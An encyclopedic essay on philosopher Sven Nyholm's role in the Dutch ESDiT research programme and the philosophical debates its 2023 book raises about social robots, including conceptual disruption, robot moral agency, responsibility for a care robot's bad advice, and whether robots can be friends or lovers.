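# Sven Nyholm and the ESDiT Programme's Work on Social Robots

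## Nyholm's part in the ESDiT programme and its 2023 book

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a Dutch research programme in philosophy that runs from 2020 to the end of 2029. Its members study technologies that change how people live and unsettle the concepts people would use to judge the change. One example is social robots, which engineers design to interact with people somewhat as another person or a pet would. These robots raise the question of whether a machine is just someone's property or could be a friend, or even a being that people can wrong. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works mostly on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI), sat on the programme's management board and led the writing of the chapter on social robots in its 2023 introductory book.

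The contraceptive pill gives an idea of what "socially disruptive" means, because it changed life even for people who didn't use it. As van de Poel, Frank and colleagues (2023) recount in *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, women who could put off pregnancy could also plan on long years of study. The share of women studying law and medicine rose steeply soon after unmarried women got access to the pill, and people began to marry later whether or not they used it. Van de Poel and colleagues acknowledge that other social forces also played a part.

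### The programme

In August 2019, ESDiT received 17.9 million euros from Gravitation, a scheme through which the Dutch education ministry funds groups of leading researchers for ten years of fundamental work. Six projects shared 113.5 million euros in that round. The other five, listed in Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research*, covered subjects such as brain genetics, crop microbes and mental disorders. ESDiT was the first philosophy project the scheme had funded, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. TU Delft's *TPM participates in new Gravitation programme* describes it more narrowly as the first in ethics and technology.

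Philip Brey, a professor of the philosophy and ethics of technology at Twente, was the main applicant and still leads the programme. Five professors from Twente, Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven applied with him.

Figures for the programme's size vary, mostly because people count different things. The 17.9 million announced in 2019 is the grant alone. By August 2020 the partners advertised a combined budget of 27 million, which includes matching funds from the participating institutions, so those institutions must have contributed roughly nine million. The seven participants in the 2019 announcement were the universities of Twente, Delft, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Wageningen and Leiden, and Utrecht's university medical centre. In 2023 the management board described the programme as led by five universities, omitting Leiden and the medical centre. Headcounts are even less consistent. A job notice of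 May 2024, AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, gives "over 100 researchers" in one sentence and over fifty a little further on, while Brey's profile at the University of Twente gives over sixty.

In the project description, TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the applicants argue that technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and climate engineering transform society and also challenge concepts like autonomy, responsibility, democracy and naturalness. Ethicists normally rely on these concepts to assess technologies, so if a technology makes the concepts doubtful, the assessment becomes doubtful too. The applicants therefore called for a "reflective turn" in which ethicists examine their own tools. When the grant was awarded, Brey similarly said that researchers must update the concepts before using them to study technology.

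This claim goes further than saying that new machines raise hard moral questions. Someone could agree that they do and still think that the old concept of responsibility, applied with care, is good enough to answer them. The claim has to be argued for each concept separately, so a grant proposal can't establish it for technology in general.

The programme has a research line for each of three domains: human beings, society and nature. These lines are called "The human condition", "The future of a free and fair society" and "Nature, life and human intervention". A fourth line combines the methods and results of the other three.

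ESDiT is now in its seventh year and still hiring. In April 2026 Hutton (2026), in *3-Year Postdoc in Metaethics / Ethics of Technology (TU Eindhoven)*, advertised a post on the programme's methods, starting in September. One question for the new researcher is whether socially disruptive technologies require new forms of ethical inquiry, so the programme is still examining the premise of its original application. PhilEvents' *Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times* lists a joint conference of ESDiT and 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of the four Dutch technical universities, in Wageningen from 4 to 6 November 2026.

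### Nyholm's role

Nyholm received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2012 and worked in Cologne before moving to the Netherlands. LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Sven Nyholm* lists him at Eindhoven from 2015 to 2019 and at Utrecht from 2019 to 2023, first as assistant and then as associate professor. Both universities belong to the ESDiT consortium, but he was not one of the six applicants for the grant.

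His work for the programme is first visible in August 2020, when Utrecht advertised a doctoral position on the ethics of humanoid robots in the programme's line on the human condition. Nyholm was the contact for applicants and was to supervise the student with Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht and Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente. The advertisement, AcademicTransfer's *PhD position for the project The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (2020), already contains several of the questions that the 2023 chapter would take up. One is whether people should rethink what makes humans morally special if humans are no longer the only ones who look and act human. Another is whom to count as agents, who act rightly or wrongly, and whom as patients, to whom others owe moral consideration. Cindy Friedman got the post. Lily Frank, an Eindhoven philosopher who shared the supervision with Nyholm, includes the project in her list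 of doctoral students, *PhD supervision*.

So Nyholm supervised research on that line. The advertisement does not call him its coordinator, and it is unclear whether he ever held that role. The evidence that he sat on the management board is the board's signed foreword to the 2023 book. He is one of twelve people listed there under the heading "current and former members", which does not separate the two groups. The book appeared in September 2023, a few months after he had left Utrecht, so the list shows that he served on the board but not when.

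Daily Nous' *Nyholm from Utrecht to LMU Munich* (2023) announced the move in January of that year. Nyholm has been professor of the ethics of artificial intelligence at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) since that summer. His LMU profile mentions no post in ESDiT. 4TU.Ethics' *Sven Nyholm* lists him as an affiliate member and alumnus of 4TU.Ethics, which is a separate organisation from ESDiT. He still uses the ESDiT programme's vocabulary. MCML's *Research Group Sven Nyholm*, the page of the Munich machine-learning centre where he heads AI ethics, includes among its 2026 publications his chapter on whether humanoid robots are "culturally sustainable or socially disruptive".

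### The 2023 book

*Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies: An Introduction* is under 200 pages long and free to read online. Nyholm is one of its eight editors. It has six chapters, each with one or two lead authors and a group of contributors. Ibo van de Poel of Delft led the introduction. The next four chapters each cover one technology: social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs. Jeroen Hopster of Utrecht led the last chapter, on conceptual disruption, the programme's term for what happens when a technology challenges the meaning of a concept.

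The authors agreed on definitions of the key terms beforehand, and they put the same questions to all four technologies:

- What impacts and social disruptions does the technology bring about, or might it?
- How does it disrupt concepts?
- What new questions does it raise, in theory and in practice?

The plan makes the cases easy to compare. It also biases the inquiry slightly, because an author who must explain *how* a technology disrupts concepts is less likely to ask whether it does.

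Sarkar (2025), in a review that shares the book's title, admires its framework but calls the book Eurocentric, because most contributors work at Dutch universities and non-Western traditions tend to appear as illustrations. His description of the contributors is fair. He is less convincing when he wishes the robots chapter had drawn more on experiments with people and robots. The pages he cites for the chapter belong to van de Poel's introduction, and the chapter itself mentions a fair number of such studies, for instance on how people respond to computer programs that return favours. One of its contributors, Giulia Perugia, is a social scientist who does this kind of research. A better complaint would be that the chapter uses the experiments in passing and seldom discusses how far they support a philosophical claim.

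### Who wrote the robots chapter

Ten people wrote the chapter *Social Robots and Society*, and its first footnote lists who did what. Sarkar calls it "Nyholm's chapter", which is natural shorthand but slightly wrong.

| Part of the chapter | First version | Further material |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Introduction and definitions | Nyholm | Puzio, Löhr, Perugia |
| 3.2 Impacts and social disruptions | Friedman | Nyholm, Dale, Puzio, Babushkina, Perugia |
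| 3.3 Conceptual disruption | Nyholm | Friedman, Dale, Puzio, Löhr, IJsselsteijn |
| 3.4 Looking ahead | Dale | Nyholm, Friedman, Puzio, Gwagwa |

Bart Kamphorst suggested edits throughout, and Nyholm did the final editing with Michael Dale, a philosopher at Hampden-Sydney College in the United States. All ten authors approved the result. Nyholm's influence is therefore greatest in the definitions and in the part on concepts, which includes the debate about the moral standing of robots. Even there, a sentence he drafted isn't necessarily his personal opinion. Much of the text reports disagreements among other philosophers, and when the authors draw on a view Nyholm has defended elsewhere, they cite him by name as they would anyone else.

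### What counts as a social robot

Karel Čapek coined the word "robot" for his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, about artificial humans who work in a factory. He took it from the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labour". Researchers today use the word more broadly, and many would rather not define it, since some common definitions include things like smartphones that nobody would call robots. The usual definition, as Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023) give it in *Social Robots and Society*, is a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and actuators (motors and other moving parts) that let it respond, in order to perform a set task.

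A shorter version is "sense, plan, act". The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, detects a chair leg in its way, works out how to carry on cleaning, and drives round the chair. That makes it a robot, even though its artificial intelligence is very limited. The categories "robot" and "AI" overlap, but plenty of AI has no body.

A *social* robot is one that its makers designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, for example by chatting or responding to touch. A well-known example is Paro, which looks like a baby seal and reacts to people in a way that some of them find soothing. Because the definition depends on the designers' aims, not on whether the machine understands or feels anything, people who disagree completely about what goes on inside robots can agree on which robots they are arguing about.

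A *humanoid* robot is designed to look and behave like a human being. Some, like Pepper, only loosely resemble a person. Others are meant to pass for a particular person, real or imaginary, and roboticists call these androids if they resemble men and gynoids if they resemble women. A robot can be social without being humanoid, as with Paro, which looks like a seal. The "Tesla Bot" that Elon Musk presented in 2021 had a human shape, but he described it as a robot for factory work rather than a social one.

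*Anthropomorphism*, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human, underlies all of this. People see faces in random patterns, and a child may say that her teddy bear is sad. Social robots are designed to trigger this tendency, and people are more likely to treat a machine as someone if it is physically present, speaks and gestures. Scholars have traditionally regarded anthropomorphism as a bias that gets in the way of knowledge, but many roboticists regard it as a tool, since people deal more easily with a machine they can treat as a social partner. Nyholm and his co-authors describe both views without endorsing either.

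The gynoid Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics, shows how far the tendency can go. Sophia has been a guest on *The Tonight Show*, has been invited to speak at the United Nations, and is an honorary citizen of Saudi Arabia. Some technologists and ethicists accuse the company of deception, arguing that it presents Sophia as having a far more advanced form of AI than it really has. If they are right, a machine of modest abilities drew a response that societies normally reserve for people. But television bookings and honorary citizenships are publicity, and we can learn little from them about whether anyone who met Sophia was confused about what it was.

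Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was a sentient person with rights, and he told the press so. He may have been confused, but he was sincere. Some commentators instead took his published transcripts as evidence that such systems were getting better at misleading people about what they are. Neither LaMDA nor ChatGPT has a face or a body, so neither is any kind of robot by the chapter's definition.

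The authors discuss chatbots even though they lack bodies, because people anthropomorphise them. Talking is a very human thing to do, so people respond to chatbots as if to someone. The authors are somewhat inconsistent about whether chatbots count as social robots, first describing them as merely "of related interest" and a few pages later as examples of "social robots or bots". The distinction matters because an argument about social robots applies to chatbots only if it depends on conversation alone, and not on touch, gesture or physical presence. In 2023 the authors also expected the two technologies to increasingly converge, with language models supplying the conversation for robots that already had bodies.

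## Conceptual disruption, and whether a robot can be an agent

Someone can thank a robot, or feel sorry for it, and still know what it is. ESDiT's claim that social robots unsettle concepts therefore needs more support than people's reactions. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2023 book, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues define a *social* disruption as a change that stops important aspects of society from continuing as before, and so causes disorder or upheaval. A *conceptual* disruption is a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may lead people to revise it.

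Social disruption and conceptual disruption can each happen without the other. A pandemic can close every school in a country without making anyone unsure what a school is. In the book's last chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) give an example of the reverse. When biologists recognised the Archaea, a kind of microbe, as a separate major group, they had to rethink how they classified living things, but this did not disrupt society.

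The mechanical ventilator is a model case of conceptual disruption. By the 1960s, doctors could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, although their brains showed no significant activity. These patients' hearts still beat, but they were as unresponsive as a dead person. Doctors needed to know whether they could take the organs for transplants, and whether switching off the machine would count as killing. A medical committee considered redefining death and eventually proposed a new concept, "brain death".

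It is a good model because people could know all the medical facts and still not know what to do. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband 2025) describes such cases as a loss of guidance, where people had relied on a concept to decide how to act and a new technology made it unreliable. The same question for robots is whether people who know how a robot works are still unsure how to treat it, or whom to blame when it fails.

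### Gap, overlap and misalignment

Hopster and colleagues distinguish three forms of conceptual disruption:

- In a *gap*, people lack the concepts they need to describe a new technology or to judge its effects.
- In an *overlap*, more than one existing concept may fit, and it is uncertain which is the most suitable. This causes trouble mainly when the concepts conflict, as "dead" and "alive" do.
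- In a *misalignment*, an existing concept seems to fit well, but its use does not express the values that its users would, on reflection, want it to express.

Misalignment is the hardest form of conceptual disruption to notice, because everyone keeps using the concept without difficulty. Nyholm and colleagues leave it out of their definition in the robots chapter, which covers only missing and conflicting concepts.

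Nyholm and colleagues' clearest example of a conflict is "alive". They write that people intuitively perceive social robots as alive in some sense, even though they know the robots aren't. Hopster and colleagues suggest treating this as an overlap, since both "alive" and "lifeless" seem to apply. But someone who knows that the robot isn't alive already knows which concept applies. Similarly, a straight stick looks bent in water, but we don't rethink the concept "straight" because of it. One of the two studies that Nyholm and colleagues cite for their claim about perception introduces a questionnaire for rating robots' social attributes, and people can rate a robot as friendly without wondering whether it is alive.

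Van de Poel and colleagues argue that there is a gap in our concepts of agency and personhood. People get upset when someone kicks a robot or abuses a voice assistant, which would be the right response if the victim were a person. Critics also want companies to design voice assistants more responsibly, because a female voice that answers harassment politely may encourage misogyny. But we don't think of persons as things to design responsibly. Van de Poel and colleagues conclude that we seem to lack a concept for something that evokes these feelings and also needs responsible design.

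Dolls fit that description quite well, though. Children love them, plenty of adults would wince to see one smashed, and parents have argued for decades about what dolls teach girls about their bodies. We can make sense of all this with the concept "doll". Van de Poel and colleagues concede in a footnote that their diagnosis assumes both responses are appropriate, and that "overlap" might be the better label if the sympathy is a mistake.

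The labels shift further in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr 2023), the article from which the book takes its three categories. One of its examples is an open letter of spring 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and warned of "digital minds". A group of AI ethicists replied that such language attributes agency to the systems when accountability belongs to the people who build them. Hopster and Löhr interpret the reply as an accusation of misalignment, in which the word "agent" may seem to fit a language model but using the word can help developers avoid responsibility.

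| What is in doubt | Diagnosis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a social robot is alive or lifeless | Overlap | Hopster and colleagues |
| Whether humanoid robots have agency or personhood | Gap | van de Poel and colleagues |
| Whether an AI system is an agent or an object | Overlap | Hopster and Löhr |
| Whether language models have agency | Misalignment | Hopster and Löhr |

So agency receives all three labels, in works published in the same year and written by some of the same people. Even the ventilator is hard to classify. Hopster and Löhr call it a gap, but patients who show signs of both life and death sound more like an overlap. Hopster and colleagues admit that people can reasonably classify the same example in different ways. The choice matters because each label suggests a different remedy. We would need a new concept to fill a gap, but could resolve an overlap by choosing between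 the concepts we have.

### What a robot would need to be an agent

Nyholm and colleagues adapt a test case from Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who wrote about artificial companions. A company presents a care robot as able to look after an elderly woman's well-being, including by telling her what to wear for the weather. One day the robot gives her the wrong advice and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to the small print, where it denies any blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk.

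The family could blame the robot only if it were a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. Nyholm and colleagues ask whether agency requires consciousness but don't settle the question. Some philosophers and roboticists think conscious robots may be possible, but consciousness is hard to define.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offered a way round this problem in 2004. They count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions:

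- It is interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets them depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The elderly woman considers only what the robot says and does. It answers her questions, reminds her unprompted to take a coat, and learns that she feels the cold, so at her level it is an agent. An engineer who reads the code might see only a program following fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what the observer can see, and an agent acts badly if it crosses it. On this account, the care robot could be a moral agent that did something bad, even if it has no mind.

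This lets investigators trace a harm to the robot and have engineers repair it or take it out of service, without first solving the problem of consciousness. But in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi defends a concept of moral agency that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. So even if the robot is a moral agent in his sense, it doesn't follow that it owes the family anything.

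The conditions may also be too easy to meet. A spam filter that updates itself overnight and learns from its user's corrections could meet them, yet few people would say it did wrong by deleting an important email. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critique of the account, finds problems with the use of all three conditions.

Carissa Véliz takes the opposite view. Nyholm and colleagues report that she calls such technologies "moral zombies", which have no consciousness or feelings and therefore cannot be moral agents. One argument for this is that a machine that has never felt cold or ill may produce the sentence "illness is bad" but can't understand why its advice mattered. That is plausible, but feelings can't be enough for moral agency, since dogs and babies have them and we don't hold either morally responsible.

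Perhaps agency depends on intention. Nyholm and colleagues contrast language models with human speakers, who have intentions, plans and desires, and who can make commitments and take on obligations. Planning alone can't be the difference, because even a Roomba plans under the "sense, plan, act" definition in the same chapter.

Commitments are more promising. A human carer who says "you won't need a coat" vouches for her advice. If it is bad, the family can ask her why she gave it, and she can explain herself, apologise and try to make amends. A robot can produce an apology, but it has no money or reputation of its own to lose, and any compensation for the woman in its care would come from the company. Nyholm and colleagues make a related point about what philosophers call reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. They say we are justified in having these attitudes towards a partner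 in a relationship, but robots fail to respond to them.

This robot's inability to answer for what it does therefore best explains why blaming it seems pointless. This explanation leaves open whether a future machine could answer for its actions. Such a machine would need some standing of its own, so that it could make a promise and bear the consequences of breaking it. It may also need consciousness, if an apology without remorse is worthless.

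Philip Brey, who leads ESDiT, suggested a more conservative solution well before the programme began. It adds a concept for machines and leaves the concept of a moral agent unchanged. Brey (2014) uses "moral factor" for anything that has moral implications within a network of people and things. The care robot would be a moral factor in the woman's illness, but not a moral agent. Brey expected that some future robots might be able to deliberate about morality but would probably still lack features that full human agency requires.

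### Who answers for the bad advice

Each of the three diagnoses fits the care-robot case to some extent. Someone who sees a gap will say that the robot is neither a carer nor an ordinary appliance, and we need a new category with its own rules. Brey's "moral factor" might be a start, though it also covers many other things.

Someone who sees an overlap will say that both "carer" and "product" fit the robot, and that we expect a carer to take responsibility for her advice and a product to work as advertised. The company takes advantage of both concepts by selling the robot as a carer and then defending itself as the seller of a product.

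Van de Poel and colleagues use responsibility as their example of a misalignment, and illustrate it with military drones and self-driving cars. People are usually considered responsible only for what they can control. If a drone selects its own target and hits civilians by mistake, the commander may have lacked control, and the drone lacks the awareness that responsibility requires. The result may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is responsible. Despite the name, van de Poel and colleagues class this as a misalignment, because the usual concept of responsibility leads to a result that conflicts with our values. Some philosophers respond that such gaps are not always bad. Others revise the concept of control, and require "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems so that someone remains responsible.

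The care robot is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the company built the robot, told customers that it could look after people, and decided to sell it. The small print is the company's attempt to avoid blame, and doesn't show that nobody deserves any. A harder case would be a robot that learned from its owner and made a mistake that no reasonable test could have revealed. Even then, the company would still have chosen to sell a machine whose mistakes it couldn't predict to people who would depend on it.

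Nyholm and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to rethink moral responsibility so that it can include artificial agents. The other is to limit how far robots may take on important roles in personal relationships.

Rethinking responsibility would do little for the woman. Blaming the robot would get her no compensation, and it might help the company, which could say the robot made the mistake. Extending a concept can also weaken it. In a footnote, Nyholm and colleagues report a similar worry that if we describe robots as respectful, we may come to equate respect with polite behaviour and lose sight of the attitude behind it.

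Restricting the robot's role has drawbacks too. If nobody else is there in the morning, the woman may be better off with advice that is usually right than with none. And it would be odd to ban a robot from recommending a coat when a weather app is allowed to. It makes more sense to restrict the marketing, because the company invited her to trust a machine as she would trust a carer.

Another, simpler option is to keep the ordinary concept of responsibility and hold the company to its promises. By Halsband's standard, this case is very different from the ventilator, because the family knew whom to complain to. The company refused to accept their complaint, and a court or a consumer law could deal with that without any new concept.

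### Changing concepts on purpose

In harder cases, Hopster and colleagues recommend *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate assessment, revision, replacement or creation of concepts. A conceptual engineer asks what people should mean by "responsibility", for example, whereas a philosopher analysing the concept tries to find out what they already mean by it. The engineer must also persuade other people to use the revised or new concept.

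Hopster and Löhr argue that when new technology prompts this work, the main aim is usually to adapt concepts rather than improve them. The concept of brain death, for example, was introduced to restore a clear line between life and death after ventilators had blurred it. Nobody had needed the concept before ventilators, so it wasn't correcting a defect in the older ones. Adapting can even mean defending a concept as it stands. In the language-model example, that would mean continuing to reserve agency for humans so that developers stay accountable.

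A well-known objection to conceptual engineering is that it changes the subject. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with exact ones, and P. F. Strawson replied that this does not address the original problem, because the new concept is about something else. Hopster and colleagues answer with the case of Pluto. Astronomers had found many objects of similar size beyond Neptune and expected to find hundreds or even thousands more. They could accept that the solar system had hundreds of planets or redefine "planet". The International Astronomical Union redefined the word, and Pluto was no longer a planet. Hopster and colleagues grant that this changed the subject, but think the new subject was better for science.

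The reply works for planets because astronomers wanted a useful classification, and the new definition gave them one. The woman's family, however, wants to know who wronged her. If philosophers redefine "moral agent" with Floridi and Sanders's three conditions, they can truthfully say that the robot was a moral agent, but the family still has no answer. Strawson's objection is therefore stronger for moral concepts than for astronomical ones.

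Astronomers also had a recognised body that could make the decision. No such body exists for "responsibility", and robot companies have a financial interest in the outcome. Hopster and colleagues ask who should take part in such decisions, but they leave the question open.

### Were the concepts ever settled, and for whom?

A concept that was never settled is difficult to disrupt, as Hopster and colleagues acknowledge about "human" and "human nature", which people have disputed throughout intellectual history. They also distinguish a concept from people's *conceptions* of it. Two people can share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of it, and so disagree about what justice requires. Similarly, Floridi and Véliz may have rival conceptions of a moral agent. If so, robots have given philosophers a new reason to argue about agency but may not have changed the concept itself.

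Nyholm and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such arguments, writing that the varied debate about whether people can wrong a robot is itself a sign of conceptual disruption. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (2025), the Delft philosopher Lane gives a good reason to doubt this. He criticises accounts that explain disruption as moral uncertainty that prompts inquiry. He points out that heated disagreement is normal in successful inquiry, in science as in ethics, because rivals force each other to make their views more precise. He argues that real disruption occurs when people no longer share enough basic judgements to argue productively. Lane is writing about social disruption, but his argument also applies to conceptual disruption. Readers of Floridi and Véliz can follow both arguments and see where they conflict, so by Lane's standard the debate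 about robot agency looks healthy.

Disruption also depends on whose concepts are at stake. Hopster and colleagues note that robots would hardly disrupt the distinction between animate and inanimate things in an animist community, whose members already ascribe agency to artefacts. Nyholm and colleagues discuss Japan, where, on one interpretation of its animist tradition, a robot identifies with its owner and is just as accountable as the owner for social harmony. This is awkward in the care-robot case, because the woman who fell ill may well be the owner, and so as accountable as the robot. A community that readily accepts robots as agents must still decide who looks after her and who pays.

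Van de Poel and colleagues anticipate Sarkar's charge of Eurocentrism and acknowledge that their book is not immune to it. The criticism matters for the argument as well as for fairness, because a claim that robots disrupt "our" concept of agency is incomplete without a definition of "we". Hopster and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to distinguish one community's concepts from another's.

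Sarkar also wants a better method for studying conceptual disruption empirically, preferably with social scientists. Hopster and colleagues themselves suggest tracking changes in how people use words across large collections of text. Researchers could check, for example, whether people increasingly write that a robot "decided" or "lied". They would then have to find out whether the writers meant it literally, since people have long used such language figuratively, as when they say that a car "refuses" to start.

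## Friendship and other relationships with robots

People also call machines friends, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously. In the robots chapter, Nyholm and colleagues mention friendship only in passing and argue about relationships in general. Nyholm discusses friendship in more detail in his own work, where his main opponent is John Danaher, a philosopher at Galway who thinks a robot could be a friend in the fullest sense.

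### What friendship requires

Danaher and most of his critics start from Aristotle, who distinguished three kinds of friendship by what the friends value in each other. Business partners may be friends because they are useful to each other, and tennis partners because they enjoy the game. In a *virtue friendship*, which Aristotle thought was the only complete kind, each friend values the other's character and wishes them well for their own sake.

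Philosophers disagree about what exactly it requires. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, lists nine conditions from the literature, including empathy and a shared life. Danaher works with four, which he first set out in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET):

- *Mutuality*: the friends share values and interests, and wish each other well.
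- *Authenticity*: they are honest and present themselves as they really are.
- *Equality*: they are on a roughly equal footing, and neither looks down on the other.
- *Diversity*: they spend time together in varied circumstances, unlike tennis partners who only ever meet on court.

### Danaher's case and Nyholm's reply

Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that robots can plausibly be virtue friends. He deals with equality and diversity by lowering the standard to one that human friends meet. Some of his closest friends are far more dexterous than he is, and he sees them only in certain settings. Robots are also better than us at some things and worse at others, and a drone could accompany its owner almost anywhere. If imperfect equality and diversity are enough for friendship between humans, he argues, they should be enough for friendship with robots.

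Ryland objects that an iPhone would pass these tests too. It has a better memory than we do, can't create art, and goes everywhere with us. She adds that friends take part in things together, while the drone might only be present. Nyholm also doubts that friendship depends on equal abilities, and considers whether it requires equal moral status instead. That would be much harder for a robot to achieve, since its "friend" can buy it, resell it and switch it off.

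Danaher bases his argument about mutuality and authenticity on performance. Nobody has direct access to a friend's inner life, so we judge that our friends share our values and care about us from what they consistently say and do. If a robot performed just as well, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend.

Nyholm rejects this argument in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). According to Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?*, he thinks that imitating friendly behaviour isn't enough, because we care about what other people think and robots have no emotions. Sand (2020) reports in a review of the book that Nyholm uses Cicero's theory of friendship to explain why robots cannot be "real" friends. For Cicero, friends love and admire each other for their virtues. Ryland attributes a milder version to Nyholm, in which friends needn't be perfectly good but do encourage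 each other to be better. Encouragement alone would be a weak test, because a running app can provide it. Admiration is more demanding, because admiring a friend's courage, for example, requires understanding what she was afraid of.

Danaher is right that behaviour is our evidence of friendship, but it doesn't follow that friendship consists of behaviour. Suppose a man learns that his mother has been paying his best friend to spend time with him. The friend never said or did anything unfriendly, yet the man would reasonably doubt that he ever had a friend. Danaher could reply that taking the money is also behaviour, so the friend's behaviour as a whole was not that of a friend. But then we must also count the fact that engineers wrote a robot's expressions of concern to please customers.

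This counts more against today's robots than against all possible robots. Durt (2022), in a review also titled *Humans and Robots*, notes that Nyholm does not argue against the possibility of robotic minds. Nyholm resists ascribing *humanlike* minds to robots, and says that a robot's inner life would be "robotic in nature". Until someone builds a robot with such an inner life, it is hard to say whether it could care about anyone.

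### Lesser kinds of friendship

As a fallback, Danaher argues that even if robots can't be virtue friends, they can still be friends of utility or pleasure, and he thinks such friendships can be one-sided. Aristotle would probably have disagreed. *Philia*, an article on the biological side of Aristotle's ethics, describes his general account of friendship as an exchange of goods based on goodwill that both parties recognize. On that account, even business friends wish each other well. Aristotle also suggests that friendships of utility and pleasure are friendships only by resemblance, so calling a robot a "pleasure friend" may concede most of Nyholm's point.

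Ryland prefers to treat friendship as a matter of degree. Mutual goodwill is the minimum, and each further component, such as empathy or shared activities, makes the friendship stronger. She compares Bill, a friend from work, with Sam, an old friend. Both are genuine friendships, but the one with Sam has more of these components. On this view, a current social robot could be a weak friend, roughly as Bill is.

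Robots may not meet even Ryland's minimum condition for friendship, which is goodwill. She explains goodwill largely by contrast with wanting to harm or exploit someone. A robot may have no wish to harm its owner, but the same is true of a kettle, so lacking that wish isn't enough for goodwill. Bill presumably hopes that his colleague's operation goes well, and a robot without hopes can't do even that.

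Friendship also requires goodwill from the human toward the machine. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue that people can't be friends with an AI agent because they would have to care about its good for its own sake, which they think makes no sense for software. Their argument avoids Danaher's point about hidden inner lives because it concerns what the human can do. But it assumes that the software has no good of its own, which a defender of conscious machines would deny.

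In a doctoral thesis at Leeds, Hornsby (2025) uses the term "quasi-friendship" for these relationships. Ryland extends an existing concept to include robots, while Hornsby introduces a new one, but they could agree completely about what the robots do.

### Love and sex robots

Nyholm and Lily Frank had already considered a more demanding relationship in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017), where they ask whether a human and a sex robot could love each other. Critics worry that sex robots will spread objectifying attitudes to sex, and mutual love, if it were possible, might ease that worry. Nyholm and Frank tentatively answer that such love is not impossible in principle but is hard to achieve, and they offer a "job description" that a robot would have to meet.

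Nyholm later summarised the ideas behind it in a chapter he wrote with Danaher and the ethicist Brian Earp. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021), in *The Technological Future of Love*, describe three common ideas about love:

- The lovers are a good match, perhaps even "made for each other".
- Each values the other as a unique and irreplaceable individual.
- They are committed to each other, in sickness and in health.

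A manufacturer could easily make a robot to suit its buyer, with the buyer's taste in films and politics. The match would be one-sided, though, since nobody would have asked what suited the robot. It is harder for a robot to be irreplaceable. In the film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with an operating system and is crushed to learn that it has similar relationships with thousands of other people. Nyholm and his co-authors note that if people grow attached to robots that are easy to copy, they may come to question the idea that a loved one can't be replaced. A robot's vow of commitment would also mean little if the robot could never have left.

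Despite these difficulties, the 2021 chapter defends "cautious optimism" about love technologies in general. It recommends judging new forms of love by other values too, such as autonomy and justice, so a development might clash with our present idea of love and still be good on balance.

### Can a robot give anything back?

Roboticists often want social robots to reciprocate, because reciprocity is central to human social life. Some of them simply mean that if you do something for me, I will do something for you. A robot can follow that rule, but so can a machine with no social abilities, such as a vending machine.

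Nyholm and colleagues cite critics who have a more demanding view of relationships. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that a relationship is meaningful only if both parties are capable of affection and concern for each other. Aimee van Wynsberghe argued in 2022 that a robot returns favours only to gain acceptance, so the relationship rests on deception.

Pets seem to be a counterexample, since people love their dogs without being their equals. Prescott and Robillard (2020) use pets to question the Aristotelian standard in *Are friends electric?*, pointing out that many people regard the bond with an animal as a model of close friendship because of its loyalty. They suggest that unequal relationships with robots might have value too. This is a good objection to the equality condition but a poor reply to Sparrow and Sparrow, because a robot dog that wags its tail when its owner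 comes home isn't pleased, as a real dog would be.

Prescott and Robillard's remark about celebrities is more useful here. A fan's admiration for a singer is one-way and can still matter a great deal to her, though she would be wrong to think that the singer was her friend. So Sparrow and Sparrow go too far if they mean that nothing one-sided can be meaningful.

### Deception and make-believe

Sparrow and Sparrow also object that we have a duty to see the world as it is, and that people fail in this duty when they take comfort in a robot's affection. Others reply that nobody objects when animals deceive each other with camouflage. This is a weak defence, because companies have a duty to be honest with their customers that animals don't have to each other.

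Make-believe is a better defence. Parents give children cuddly toys and tell them stories about talking animals without wronging them. Drawing on this idea, Hornsby holds that someone who believes a robot is her friend is deluded, but that she is playing a game if she knowingly imagines the friendship. The same robot may have users of both kinds, so inspecting the robot alone isn't enough to determine whether it deceives anyone.

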